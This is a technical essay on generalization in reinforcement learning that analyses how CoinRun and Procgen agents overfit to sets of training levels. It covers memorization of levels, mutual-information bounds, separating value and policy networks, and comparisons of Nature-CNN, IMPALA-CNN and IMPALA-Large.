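Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by their test scores and using the gap as a supplement. The gap can break a tie between methods with nearly equal test scores, and it can help someone who cares more about a predictable result than a high average one. Suppose one agent scores 95% in training and 80% on new levels, and another scores 80% and 78%. The first is better on these new levels, but the second agent's training score is a more reliable guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

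Ranking agents by shortfall gives the same order as ranking them by test score, since the shortfall is a constant minus the test score, but the shortfall also provides an upper reference point. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained CoinRun agents on 500 levels for 256 million timesteps, used an agent trained on an unbounded set of levels as this reference and called it the gold standard for generalization. The paper's test levels came from a different unbounded set, so they would not favor that agent.

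This reference point also has weaknesses. It depends on the network and the length of training, so if a network plays badly even with unlimited levels, every shortfall looks small. It requires a generator that can produce unlimited levels, so researchers could not have calculated it for the Sonic benchmark, which has 47 training levels. Using it also means comparing agents from separate training runs, which adds random variation. This variation affects the gap less because the gap is the difference between the same agent's scores on training and test levels.

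Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured a lower reference point, the score of an agent that picks every action at random. On new levels of Procgen's CoinRun in easy mode, this agent averaged 3.28 out of 10, which means that it reached the coin in about a third of episodes. Its score is −0.34 on the scale that Procgen's designers use to compare games, where zero is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. If the top of the scale is a coin in every episode, the agent trained without the screen must have scored about 5 out of 10.

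Arithmetic, random play on the scale: (3.28 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5) ≈ −0.34.

An agent that has learned only to run right and jump often could therefore finish around half of these levels. The figures do not carry over directly to the 2018 game, because it has seven actions instead of Procgen's fifteen and a different mix of difficulties. But they suggest that agents trained on 100 levels did not need any skill in reading a level for a good part of their 66.8% success rate. If so, the rise from 66.8% to 87.6% is a larger share of the range that learning can affect than it would be if scores started from zero.

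Keshari also found that a test score can depend heavily on how the agent picks actions during the test. It can sample them from the policy's probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable one. The same CoinRun agents, trained for 8 million timesteps on 200 levels, averaged 5.72 with the first method and 3.57 with the second, which was hardly better than random play. The choice makes little difference when a policy is nearly certain of its actions. Agents trained for 256 million timesteps are probably closer to that state, but details like this can still matter when published gaps differ by only one or two points.

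### Overfitting below 4,000 levels

In December 2018, Cobbe and colleagues reported that Nature-CNN agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeably even with 16,000. The gaps they had measured by then were on the hard test, 39.6 points at 4,000 levels and 19.0 at 16,000.

The claim about small training sets holds on every measure. With 500 levels, the smallest of the four figures is the 2019 shortfall of about 19.5 points, well above the largest standard deviation in the 2018 table, 2.9 points.

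It is harder to see why the line should be at 4,000. The 2019 gap at 4,000 levels is still 11.8 points, and agents fail on new levels more than twice as often as on familiar ones (22% against 10%). On the 2018 test, success rose with every increase in training levels, and each rise was more than three times its standard error. The gains from doubling the training set were:

| Increase in training levels | Gain on new high-difficulty levels (points) |
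|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 7.3 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 10.6 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 9.1 |

Test success rose fastest just after 4,000 training levels. Training success had fallen to about 90% by then and stayed close to that as the number of levels increased. A researcher who took 4,000 levels as enough to avoid serious overfitting would have stopped partway through the improvement in test success.

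### Overfitting at 16,000 levels

The claim about 16,000 levels depends much more on which measure is used. The 2018 shortfall is better evidence than the 2018 gap of 19.0 points, because a gap of 13.7 points appears even for agents that cannot overfit. Agents trained on 16,000 levels succeeded on 70.3% of new hard levels, 6.9 points below the 77.2% for agents trained on an unbounded set of levels. The standard error of that difference can be calculated from the two standard deviations and the five runs behind each average.

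Arithmetic, standard error: √((1.18² + 1.54²) ÷ 5) ≈ 0.87 points.

The shortfall is about eight times as large, so chance cannot explain it. On hard levels, 16,000 training levels were clearly worse than an unlimited supply.

On the 2019 test, the shortfall is 2.5 points. This is small but probably real, because it would be nearly three times its standard error even if scores on this easier test varied between runs as much as they did on the hard one. According to the estimate by difficulty above, almost all of it comes from hard levels.

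The 2019 gap of 1.7 points is the weakest evidence of the four. Unbounded agents have a gap of about 0.8 points on the same test, which must come from the choice of test episodes or another small difference in measurement. That leaves about 0.9 points for overfitting, which could easily be chance with only five runs per training set size. Results on the hard levels show that more training levels would still have helped Nature-CNN agents, although the 2019 gap alone could reasonably suggest that they had stopped overfitting by 16,000 levels.

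## How agents memorise levels

Nature-CNN agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels failed on about three new levels in ten, even though those 500 levels contain many examples of every obstacle in the game and the agents attempted each level thousands of times. Much of the explanation is that, on a fixed set of levels, an agent can earn more reward by recognizing the level and following a route that suits it than by relying on general skill. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically and tested it on CoinRun in *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

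### A level as a fixed function

Bertran and colleagues call each training level an instance and define it as a function that takes a sequence of actions and returns the resulting game states, images and rewards. Each sequence has exactly one outcome, so all the ways of playing a level form a tree with seven branches at every timestep, one for each action. After 10 timesteps the tree has about 282 million paths.

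On an unfamiliar level, an agent cannot know whether there is a saw beyond the right edge of the image, and can at best estimate how often saws appear in such places. On a finite set of training levels, the agent can remove this uncertainty by recognising which level it is playing.

An agent needs little information to identify the level it is in. If each yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates, nine facts can pick out one level among 500, and 14 can pick out one among 16,000. The background theme is one clue, and the layout is another, since perhaps only one level in the set has two enemies before the first platform. Cobbe and colleagues' main agents had no memory, so they could use only the clues in a single image. Bertran and colleagues' agents had a recurrent layer, so they could collect clues over a whole episode. Memory is useful in any level, for example to keep track of an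 enemy that has just left the screen, but it also makes levels easier to identify.

Bertran and colleagues also proved that, averaged over all the random training sets the generator could produce, the outcomes of an action match the rules of the full game (their Lemma 1) and a policy's average score matches its true score (Lemma 2). Lemma 2 holds for a policy chosen without reference to the training set. Training breaks that condition because it adjusts the policy to the levels in the set, so the policy's score on those levels is no longer a fair measure of its true score.

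### Why a level-specific route earns more

Lemma 3 compares policies that can use the identity of the level with policies that can use only what they infer about the current state of the game. On the training levels, the best policy that uses the level's identity earns at least as much as the best one that does not, but on the game as a whole, the best policy based on the state of the game earns at least as much as the one fitted to the training levels. The policies would tie if the same way of playing were best in every level.

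A running jump shows how the two policies can come apart. Suppose that a character runs toward a ledge and the landing place is beyond the edge of the image. With a running jump, it reaches the coin after 80 timesteps. If it stops and looks first, it needs 100. In one level out of ten, a saw stands at the landing place and kills a character that jumps. With a coin worth 1 and the discount factor of 0.999 from Cobbe and colleagues' study, the values are:

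The careful route has a value of about 0.905 (0.999<sup>100</sup>). A running jump has a value of about 0.923 (0.999<sup>80</sup>) when the landing place is safe, but only about 0.831 (0.9 × 0.923) in an unfamiliar level.

In an unfamiliar level, the careful route is clearly better. An agent that recognizes its training levels can jump in the nine safe ones and take the careful route in the tenth. This averages 0.921, which is better than always taking the careful route, so training favors it. In a new level, the cue that made the agent jump, such as a background pattern, has no connection with the landing place. If the agent jumps every time, it dies at one in ten such ledges and survives a level with three of them only 73% of the time.

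The advantage on the training levels is small here because the agent saves only 20 timesteps. It would be larger at a ledge with no careful route. There, an agent that didn't know the level would lose the coin one time in ten, while an agent that recognized the level could wait for a different moment or jump a different distance. On either kind of ledge, the training score does not show that the jump depends on knowing the level.

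Bertran and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a simpler and more extreme game, a slot machine with many buttons. Suppose one of 100 buttons pays 60% of the time and the rest pay 30%. The best general policy is to keep pressing the good button. If the machine's random outcomes are fixed in advance, as in a level with a fixed seed, some button pays at almost every moment. An agent that has memorized which button pays at each moment wins nearly every time. On a machine with newly drawn outcomes, the same agent wins about 31% of the time, because its presses are now practically random.

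### A bound on the gap

Lemma 4 limits how large the generalization gap can be:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left|V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\,\mathrm{MI}(I,\pi)}$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of training levels, $V^I_\pi$ is the policy's expected return on them, $V_\pi$ is its expected return on the whole game, and $C$ is the width of the range of possible returns. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one could learn from the policy about which levels it trained on. The bound shrinks as the number of levels rises or MI falls.

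The result adapts a theorem from supervised learning. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(S;W)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $I(S;W)$ is the mutual information between the training set and what the algorithm learned from it, and $\sigma$ describes how widely the score on one example can vary. For a score that always lies between $a$ and $b$, $\sigma$ can be $(b-a)/2$.

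Lemma 4 differs from Xu and Raginsky's theorem in two ways. It uses $C$ for $\sigma$ where $C/2$ would do, which is harmless but makes the bound twice as large as it needs to be. The position of the absolute value signs matters more. The theorem bounds the absolute value of the average gap, so training sets that happen to be easy can cancel out ones that happen to be hard. Lemma 4 as written bounds the average absolute gap, for which Xu and Raginsky have a separate theorem that adds log 2 to the information. Without that addition, the bound would be exactly zero for a policy that has learned nothing from its levels. But if such a policy can finish 90% of all levels, its success rate on a random 500 will typically differ from 90% by about one percentage point.

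The averages over five runs in Cobbe and colleagues' study are estimates of the average gap, so Xu and Raginsky's original form fits them. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, which makes $\sigma$ one half and simplifies the bound to

$$\text{average gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}$$

with the information $I$ in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). What this allows at 500 and 16,000 levels depends entirely on how much information the policy carries:

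| Information about the training levels | Largest gap with 500 levels (points) | Largest gap with 16,000 levels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 108 bits in total | 27 | 4.8 |
| 500 bits in total | 59 | 10 |
| 1 bit per level | 59 | 59 |
| 32 bits per level | 333 | 333 |
| *Gap measured on the 2019 test* | *27.3* | *1.7* |

If the total information stays the same, using 32 times as many levels reduces the bound by a factor of 5.7. If the information grows in proportion to the number of levels, the two cancel and the bound stays the same. The 32-bit row is the upper limit because a level's seed fits in 32 bits. A bound of 333 points is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 100 points.

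The bound does not predict the measured curve. Bertran and colleagues did not estimate how much information their policies carried, and without that number the formula gives only the direction of the effect. The measured gap also fell by a factor of 16 between 500 and 16,000 levels, much faster than the square root alone would give.

The formula is more informative in reverse, because a measured gap implies a minimum amount of information. For Nature-CNN agents, that minimum is about 31 bits with 100 levels, 108 with 500, 161 with 4,000 and 13 with 16,000. The true amounts could be far higher, but these minimums are tiny for networks with so many weights. A large gap therefore does not require a detailed record of every level, since about a fifth of a bit per level would be enough at 500 levels.

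Other papers report difficulties with generalization bounds based on mutual information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the mutual information between the training data and the result of training can be infinite when the data are continuous and fully determine the result. This can't happen in CoinRun because it has a finite number of seeds. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) called earlier bounds hard to compute. They proposed one based on the information the result carries about each training example separately, which they say is easy to estimate.

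### Speed on familiar levels

If agents use shortcuts that depend on knowing the level, they should finish familiar levels faster than a cautious player would. Bertran and colleagues checked this by training IMPALA-CNN agents with a recurrent layer. Their baseline agent, which had 500 training levels, collected the coin on 97.4% of training levels and 74.7% of new ones. The agent with the unbounded training set managed 91.4% and 90.5%. (They also trained agents with several regularizers, which generally lay between these two.)

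On the training levels that the agents finished, the unbounded agent took an average of 4.65 timesteps longer than the baseline, with a standard deviation of 8.39. An average episode lasted 45 to 50 timesteps, so the baseline was about a tenth faster. On the new levels that they finished, the unbounded agent was only 1.51 timesteps slower on average, with a standard deviation of 12.49. The baseline was therefore faster mainly on levels it had practiced on, as the theory predicts.

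The evidence is modest, though. The spread is wide enough that the baseline was probably the slower of the two on a substantial minority of levels. The comparison includes only finished levels, so it omits reckless jumps in new levels that ended in death. A practiced player can also be faster without taking risks.

Bertran and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which rewards speed much more than the 0.999 in Cobbe and colleagues' study. At 0.99, a running jump that saves 20 timesteps is worthwhile as long as the landing place is deadly less than 18% of the time, compared with 2% at 0.999. Cobbe and colleagues' agents had less reason to hurry, so their shortcuts may have saved less time.

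Bertran and colleagues also compared how often the agents chose each action in a level. They used the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The baseline's divergence from the unbounded agent averaged 0.57 on both training and new levels. The baseline had therefore learned a different style of play and kept it on new levels, where it had no knowledge of the level to rely on.

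### What a network learns from 100 levels and from 100,000

Speed is an indirect sign of memorisation. In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, looked for more direct signs in CoinRun agents. They used the original game and PPO, with a smaller image network of five convolutional layers and no memory. They trained their main agent on freshly generated levels for about 2 billion timesteps, nearly eight times as long as Cobbe and colleagues' runs, and it failed on about one level in 200.

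The team used a method called attribution to see which parts of an image raised or lowered the network's value estimate. In the main agent, these were mostly things that matter in any level, such as saws, enemies and the coin. Its mistakes also involved such objects. At one point, its estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

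The researchers then edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to saws. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible instead, the unedited agent hit a saw in 32.2% of levels. The agent was evidently relying on seeing the saws, because hiding them would have caused far fewer collisions if it had memorised their positions.

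An agent trained on only 100 levels, by contrast, had a value estimate that rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end, and the features behind it concentrated on irrelevant background objects. A network that could predict how many timesteps remained would produce the same smooth rise. In a level that takes 100 timesteps, the correct value for an agent that never dies climbs from 0.905 at the start to 1 at the coin, in tiny, nearly equal steps. Saws and enemies don't affect this value, because the agent is certain to get past them.

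To see how this change happens, the researchers trained two agents for each of seven training set sizes and tested them on 10,000 training levels and 10,000 new ones, drawn with replacement. Two researchers independently judged whether each of the eight features the interface found in an agent was interpretable. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same kind of object and affected the value in a way that made sense. The table shows results averaged over the two agents and ratings averaged over the four agent-researcher pairs.

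| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) | Generalization gap (points) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Range of the four ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97 | 63.0 | 37.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 99.84 | 67.3 | 32.5 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 99.69 | 74.2 | 25.5 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 99.56 | 90.1 | 9.4 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 99.43 | 97.5 | 1.9 | 68 | 54–90 |
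| 30,000 | 99.53 | 98.8 | 0.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.47 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 84 | 70–96 |

Success on new levels rose by only 11 percentage points when the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000. It rose by another 16 points between 1,000 and 3,000, and passed 97% at 10,000. The two agents trained on each number of levels differed by less than 2.5 points, so the shape of the curve is reliable even with only two runs each.

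These agents' training success hardly fell as levels were added, whereas Nature-CNN's fell from 99.5% to 89.2%. These agents could play thousands of levels almost perfectly, and the gap between training and test success narrowed almost entirely because they played new levels better. Both the network and the training differ from the original study, and the table doesn't separate their effects. At 100 levels, however, Nature-CNN agents succeeded on 66.8% of new levels and these agents on a similar 63.0%, so neither the different network nor the different training improved generalisation from 100 levels.

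The team explained the pattern with their diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training material varies enough at that level. A network that keeps seeing the same few layouts doesn't need a general saw detector. CoinRun's generator mainly varies the positions of objects, and the researchers found most of their interpretable features in the network's third layer, which locates objects. They had much more trouble finding them in the layers before and after it.

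The ratings support this less firmly than the success rates do. For an agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters did not know the number of training levels, but they could sometimes guess it from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate a trend. The team called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The average ratings also lag behind the success rates. Agents trained on 3,000 levels already finished 90% of new levels, but the raters found only about a third of their features interpretable.

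### Does the value estimate cause the memorisation?

The smoothly rising value curve suggests that agents may memorise levels because the policy and the value estimate come from one network. If an accurate value estimate requires recognising the level, training pushes the network to learn features that identify levels, and the policy may start to rely on those features too.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, made this argument with two levels of *Ninja*, another Procgen platform game. Both levels start the same way apart from the colors of the background and walls, and in both the best action is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 timesteps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the starting situation is worth 0.976 of the reward in the short level and 0.951 in the long one. Nothing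 at the start of a level shows how long it is, so the network can predict the difference only from clues such as the background color. An agent in a new level can't make this prediction, but it doesn't need to, because moving right is still correct.

To test the argument, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on sets of 200 to 10,000 Procgen levels and measured the error of their value estimates. Agents trained on more levels had higher test scores and larger errors. In one *Ninja* level, the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line through the episode, similar to the smooth curve of the CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow such a line.

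These results fit the argument but can't establish it. Larger training sets raise test scores for many reasons, and they also make values harder to predict because there are more levels to remember. Test scores and the difficulty of predicting values would therefore rise together even if the value estimate didn't harm the policy.

Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks, and trained the policy network to predict the advantage of each action instead of the value. The advantage depends less on how far away the coin is, because it compares an action with the agent's usual play from the same position. On a scale where PPO scores 100 across the 16 Procgen games, this method scored 162 on new levels and 131 on training levels. In the four games where they tried variants, test scores were lower than with the full method, both when the separate policy network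 predicted the value and when a shared network also predicted the advantage.

The gain was larger on new levels than on training levels, which suggests less overfitting, though part of the gain came from better learning in general. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting the advantage helps.

The researchers also tried to remove information about the remaining time directly. They trained an additional network to tell which of two images from an episode came first, using only the policy network's features, and penalized the policy network when the additional network succeeded. The average test score rose from 162.3 to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6 for each. Either the separate networks had already removed most of the harmful information, or a count of the remaining timesteps was never the main problem.

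Two papers from 2026 touch on the same question in other settings. *WCM* deals with robots controlled by models that take in images and language. Fixing the value estimate at zero during reinforcement learning gave better results than a standard value estimate under conditions outside the training range, and similar results within it. The paper presents this only as a sign that overfitting may be linked to the value estimate. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* compares agents with shared and separate value estimates on 200 fixed Procgen levels, but it gives final scores only for those training levels, so the scores can't show whether the agents memorised them.

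In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, including CoinRun, and estimated how much information a network's internal features contain about which training level the current image comes from. Compared with PPO's shared network, a separate policy network contained 20% less of this information, and a separate value network contained 35% more. Predicting values therefore seems to require recognizing levels, while choosing actions requires it less.

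Separate policy and value networks also played better on both training and new levels. They outperformed even a shared network with four times as many weights, so size alone doesn't account for the improvement. Earlier researchers had found that simply separating the networks made PPO learn much worse. Garcin and colleagues trained the policy network for one pass over each rollout and the value network for nine, which may explain the difference.

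The percentages from Garcin and colleagues can't be put into Lemma 4. The lemma concerns how much information the finished policy contains about the whole training set, while they estimated how much information one image's features contain about the current level. With 500 levels, the second quantity is at most 6.2 nats, which is enough to identify one level out of 500. If it were the right quantity for the lemma, the simplified bound would limit the average gap to 8 points, but CoinRun's measured gap was 27.3 points.

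Some level-specific information is also unavoidable. A good agent jumps more often in a level full of saws than in an easy one, so even features that encode only "jump now" would help an observer guess the level. Agents can even benefit from value information in the policy network. Phasic Policy Gradient, a variant of PPO by several of CoinRun's designers, keeps separate networks but regularly trains the policy network to predict values, using data from many rollouts at once. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, its policy network retained about 75% of the level-specific information available in the images, compared with 52% for PPO with separate networks, yet it scored higher on new levels. They attribute this to the larger and more varied batches, which favor value information that holds across levels. A policy network can evidently carry much information about its training levels without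 depending on it to choose actions.

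## What a larger network changed

Nature-CNN agents failed on about one level in ten even with an unlimited supply of training levels, so the network was part of the problem. Cobbe and colleagues therefore repeated the whole experiment with IMPALA-CNN, a deeper network, and tried a larger variant, IMPALA-Large, in two further comparisons.

### The three networks

All three networks are mainly stacks of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. Each filter's sums form a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs in the image. The same weights apply everywhere, so a filter that responds to the teeth of a saw does so wherever the saw is.

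Nature-CNN has three such layers. The first has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move 4 pixels at a time, which reduces a 64-by-64 image to a 15-by-15 grid. The second and third have 64 smaller filters each and reduce the grid to 6 by 6 and then 4 by 4. The network then flattens the result into a list of 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 numbers and passes it to a dense layer, in which every input has its own weight for each of 512 outputs. The network calculates the action probabilities and the value estimate from those 512 numbers.

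IMPALA-CNN takes its name from a DeepMind system for training agents on many machines at once. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) presented the system and the network together in *IMPALA*. Their version of the network had 15 convolutional layers, a memory and 1.6 million weights. Cobbe and colleagues kept the convolutional design, dropped the memory and trained with PPO rather than IMPALA's training method.

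The network consists of three blocks. Each starts with a layer of 3-by-3 filters, followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood and so halves the height and width of the grid. Two residual units follow. A residual unit passes its input $x$ through two more convolutional layers, which calculate some function $F$, and adds the input back to the result:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

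If the two layers can't improve on their input, $F(x)$ can stay near zero and the input passes through unchanged. The learning signal can also pass directly back to earlier layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. The three blocks have 16, 32 and 32 channels. The last block outputs an 8-by-8 grid with 32 channels, or 2,048 numbers, which a dense layer reduces to 256.

IMPALA-Large has five of these blocks and twice as many channels. Each block halves the grid's width and height, so the last one outputs a 2 by 2 grid.

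*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the three networks have 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 weights. A layer-by-layer count gives the same totals and shows where the weights are. The last column multiplies each layer's weights by the number of positions where the network applies them.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Weights in those layers | Weights in the dense layer | Multiplications per image (millions) |
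|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 3 | 75,936 | 524,800 | 3.7 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 15 | 97,600 | 524,544 | 31 |
| IMPALA-Large | 25 | 758,016 | 65,792 | 123 |

IMPALA-CNN is therefore "larger" than Nature-CNN in that it is deeper and does about eight times as much computation per image, but it has only 4% more weights. Their dense layers are practically the same size. IMPALA-Large has more weights in total, but its dense layer is only an eighth as big because the grid is so small by the time it reaches that layer.

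### IMPALA-CNN on the nine training sets

With 100 training levels, the choice of network made no difference. On the 2019 test, IMPALA-CNN agents collected the coin in 66.6% of new levels and Nature-CNN agents in 66.8%. Cobbe and colleagues write that IMPALA-CNN did better on new levels across all training sets, which their own figures contradict at this one size. With more levels, IMPALA-CNN pulled ahead quickly:

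| Training levels | IMPALA-CNN, success on new levels (%) | IMPALA-CNN, generalization gap (points) | Training levels Nature-CNN needed for the same success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.6 | 32.8 | About 100 |
| 500 | 80.3 | 18.9 | Between 4,000 and 8,000 |
| 2,000 | 90.9 | 6.9 | Not reached (90.0% on the unbounded set) |
| 4,000 | 95.9 | 1.8 | Not reached |

An IMPALA-CNN agent trained on 2,000 levels played new levels slightly better than a Nature-CNN agent trained on about two million. With 4,000 training levels, IMPALA-CNN agents failed on 4% of new levels, while Nature-CNN agents failed on 22%. IMPALA-CNN's generalization gap at 4,000 levels was about as small as Nature-CNN's at 16,000.

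The harder 2018 test stretches these differences. IMPALA-CNN's lead at 500 levels is 9.8 points on the 2019 test and 18.3 on the hard one. The hard-test results for all nine set sizes, averaged over five runs, are:

| Training levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels (%) | IMPALA-CNN, new hard levels (%) | Nature-CNN, new hard levels (%) | IMPALA-CNN's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 30.4 | 30.5 | −0.1 |
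| 500 | 99.2 | 54.8 | 36.6 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 66.4 | 39.4 | 27.0 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 78.7 | 43.3 | 35.4 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 87.2 | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 93.3 | 61.2 | 32.1 |
| 12,000 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 67.6 | 26.6 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 70.3 | 24.1 |
| Unbounded | 98.1 | 95.5 | 77.2 | 18.4 |

The two kinds of agent also tie at 100 levels on this test. Their averages differ by a tenth of a point, and the standard deviations between runs are 2 to 3 points. Both succeeded on more than 99% of their training levels. The five-layer network from the interpretability study did no better on new levels when trained on 100 levels. Apparently, when an agent can finish every training level by recognizing it, training a better network does little to make it learn anything else.

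IMPALA-CNN needed far fewer training levels than Nature-CNN before its score rose quickly. Going from 100 to 500 levels raised IMPALA-CNN's score on hard levels by 24.5 points and Nature-CNN's by 6.1. IMPALA-CNN made its largest gains per doubling between 500 and 2,000 levels, while Nature-CNN made its largest between 4,000 and 8,000. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 levels still raised Nature-CNN's score by 9.1 points, but IMPALA-CNN's by only 1.1.

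IMPALA-CNN agents had little to gain from more than 16,000 training levels. With that many, they scored 1.1 points lower on hard levels than IMPALA-CNN agents trained on an unbounded set, compared with a gap of 6.9 points for Nature-CNN. The 1.1-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so slight overfitting probably remained. With unbounded training levels, IMPALA-CNN agents also scored only 2.6 points lower on hard test levels than on training levels, compared with 13.7 points lower for Nature-CNN.

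IMPALA-CNN did better than Nature-CNN on new levels partly because it did better on the training levels. Its success on training levels never fell below 97.7%, whereas Nature-CNN's fell to about 89% and stayed there. The gap is training success minus test success, so IMPALA-CNN's lead on new levels equals its lead on training levels plus the amount by which its gap is smaller.

With 500 training levels, the larger network led the smaller one by about 9.8 points on unseen levels. Better play on the training levels accounted for 1.3 points of that lead, and a smaller gap between performance on training and unseen levels accounted for 8.4 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). With 4,000 training levels, the lead was 17.5 points, of which 7.5 came from better play on the training levels and 10.0 from a smaller gap.

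At 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN's advantage over Nature-CNN therefore comes almost entirely from better generalization. At 4,000, over 40% of the advantage comes from IMPALA-CNN agents playing the training levels themselves better. This split is approximate, because with thousands of levels an agent's training score also depends on how well what it learns in one level carries over to the others.

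### IMPALA-Large and the unbounded set

Cobbe and colleagues compared all three networks after training on the same 500 levels and on the unbounded set, with three runs each. IMPALA-Large did best in both settings, followed by IMPALA-CNN and then Nature-CNN. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, so there is no table for IMPALA-Large across the nine training-set sizes, and the published figures don't show how many levels it would need to close its generalization gap.

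Networks larger than IMPALA-Large brought diminishing returns, and the researchers stopped there, partly because training time can rise dramatically. IMPALA-Large does about four times as much arithmetic per image as IMPALA-CNN. The researchers still expected much larger networks to generalize better, as in supervised learning, but left the question to later work.

Comparing networks on an unbounded set of levels requires no separate test, because an agent's training score there is also its score on unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues call this a reasonable but imperfect proxy for generalization. Well-chosen training settings, such as a better learning rate, can make an agent learn faster without making it extract more general skill from a fixed set of levels. An agent on the unbounded set also gains nothing by memorizing levels, so the comparison cannot show how a network behaves when memorizing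 would raise its training score.

IMPALA-CNN's lead on hard levels is about 18 points with either an unbounded set of training levels or 500 levels, but it is zero at 100 levels and twice as large at 4,000. A researcher who had run only the unbounded comparison would have ranked the networks correctly but learned very little about how the lead depends on the number of training levels.

### Weights, depth and residual connections

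The number of weights does not explain the gain from Nature-CNN to IMPALA-CNN. The two networks have 600,000 and 622,000 weights and equally large dense layers, yet their scores on new levels differed by 17.5 points after training on 4,000 levels. The difference must come from how the convolutional part works, and IMPALA-CNN differs from Nature-CNN there in several ways. It has five times as many layers, uses smaller filters, adds residual connections, shrinks the grid by pooling instead of by moving the filters in large steps, and keeps a finer final grid. The CoinRun study did not test these changes one at a time.

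Song and colleagues favored an explanation based on the residual design. They built artificial tasks in which an agent controls a simple simulated system that it sees as an image. Half of the image shows the system the same way in every level, and the other half shows it differently in each level. An agent can use either half to earn reward on its training levels, but only the first half is useful in a new level. The three networks ranked in the same order as on CoinRun, with IMPALA-Large best, although these images look nothing like a game. So the ranking does not seem to depend on how well the networks suit CoinRun's graphics.

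The researchers then showed the agents only the half that changes between levels, so the agents could only memorize the levels. On one of these memorization tests, Nature-CNN could learn 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could learn 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-Large, the network with the most weights, could not learn even 2. Song and colleagues call this effect implicit regularization, meaning that the architecture steers training toward simpler solutions without any added penalty.

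The idea only partly fits CoinRun. IMPALA-CNN finished 99.4% of its training levels when trained on 100 levels and 98% when trained on 16,000, so it fit real levels well. With 100 levels, it also overfitted as badly as Nature-CNN. An image without stable features may be much harder for it to memorize than a platform game, where an agent can combine some general skill with recognition of the level.

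Song and colleagues also found that both networks relied on useless cues in the Sonic benchmark. Their agents attended to the timer in the corner of the screen, which advances as the character does. When the researchers covered the timer and scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. IMPALA-CNN gained at least as much as Nature-CNN, so its design had not led it to ignore the timer.

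Larger networks from image classification also overfitted when trained on few levels. Song and colleagues trained a range of them on 100 CoinRun levels, where collecting the coin earned 10 points. Nearly all scored 10 on the training levels, but scores on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5, rounded to the nearest half point. On new levels, residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so tripling the depth did not improve the score. IMPALA-Large with batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values inside a network, also scored 5.5. Inception-v4 and MobileNet-v1, which have no residual connections, scored 6.0 and 5.5, so residual connections can't be essential.

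### Width alone

The Procgen paper isolates one of the changes, the width of the network. Cobbe and colleagues kept the depth and design of IMPALA-CNN fixed and multiplied the number of channels in every layer by 1, 2 or 4. They trained each version on all 16 games, both on unlimited levels and on sets of 500, with three runs per game. They divided the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, by the square root of the multiplier, so the widest network had half the learning rate of the narrowest. They kept all other settings the same, after finding that changing the batch size and the number of passes through the data brought no obvious gain.

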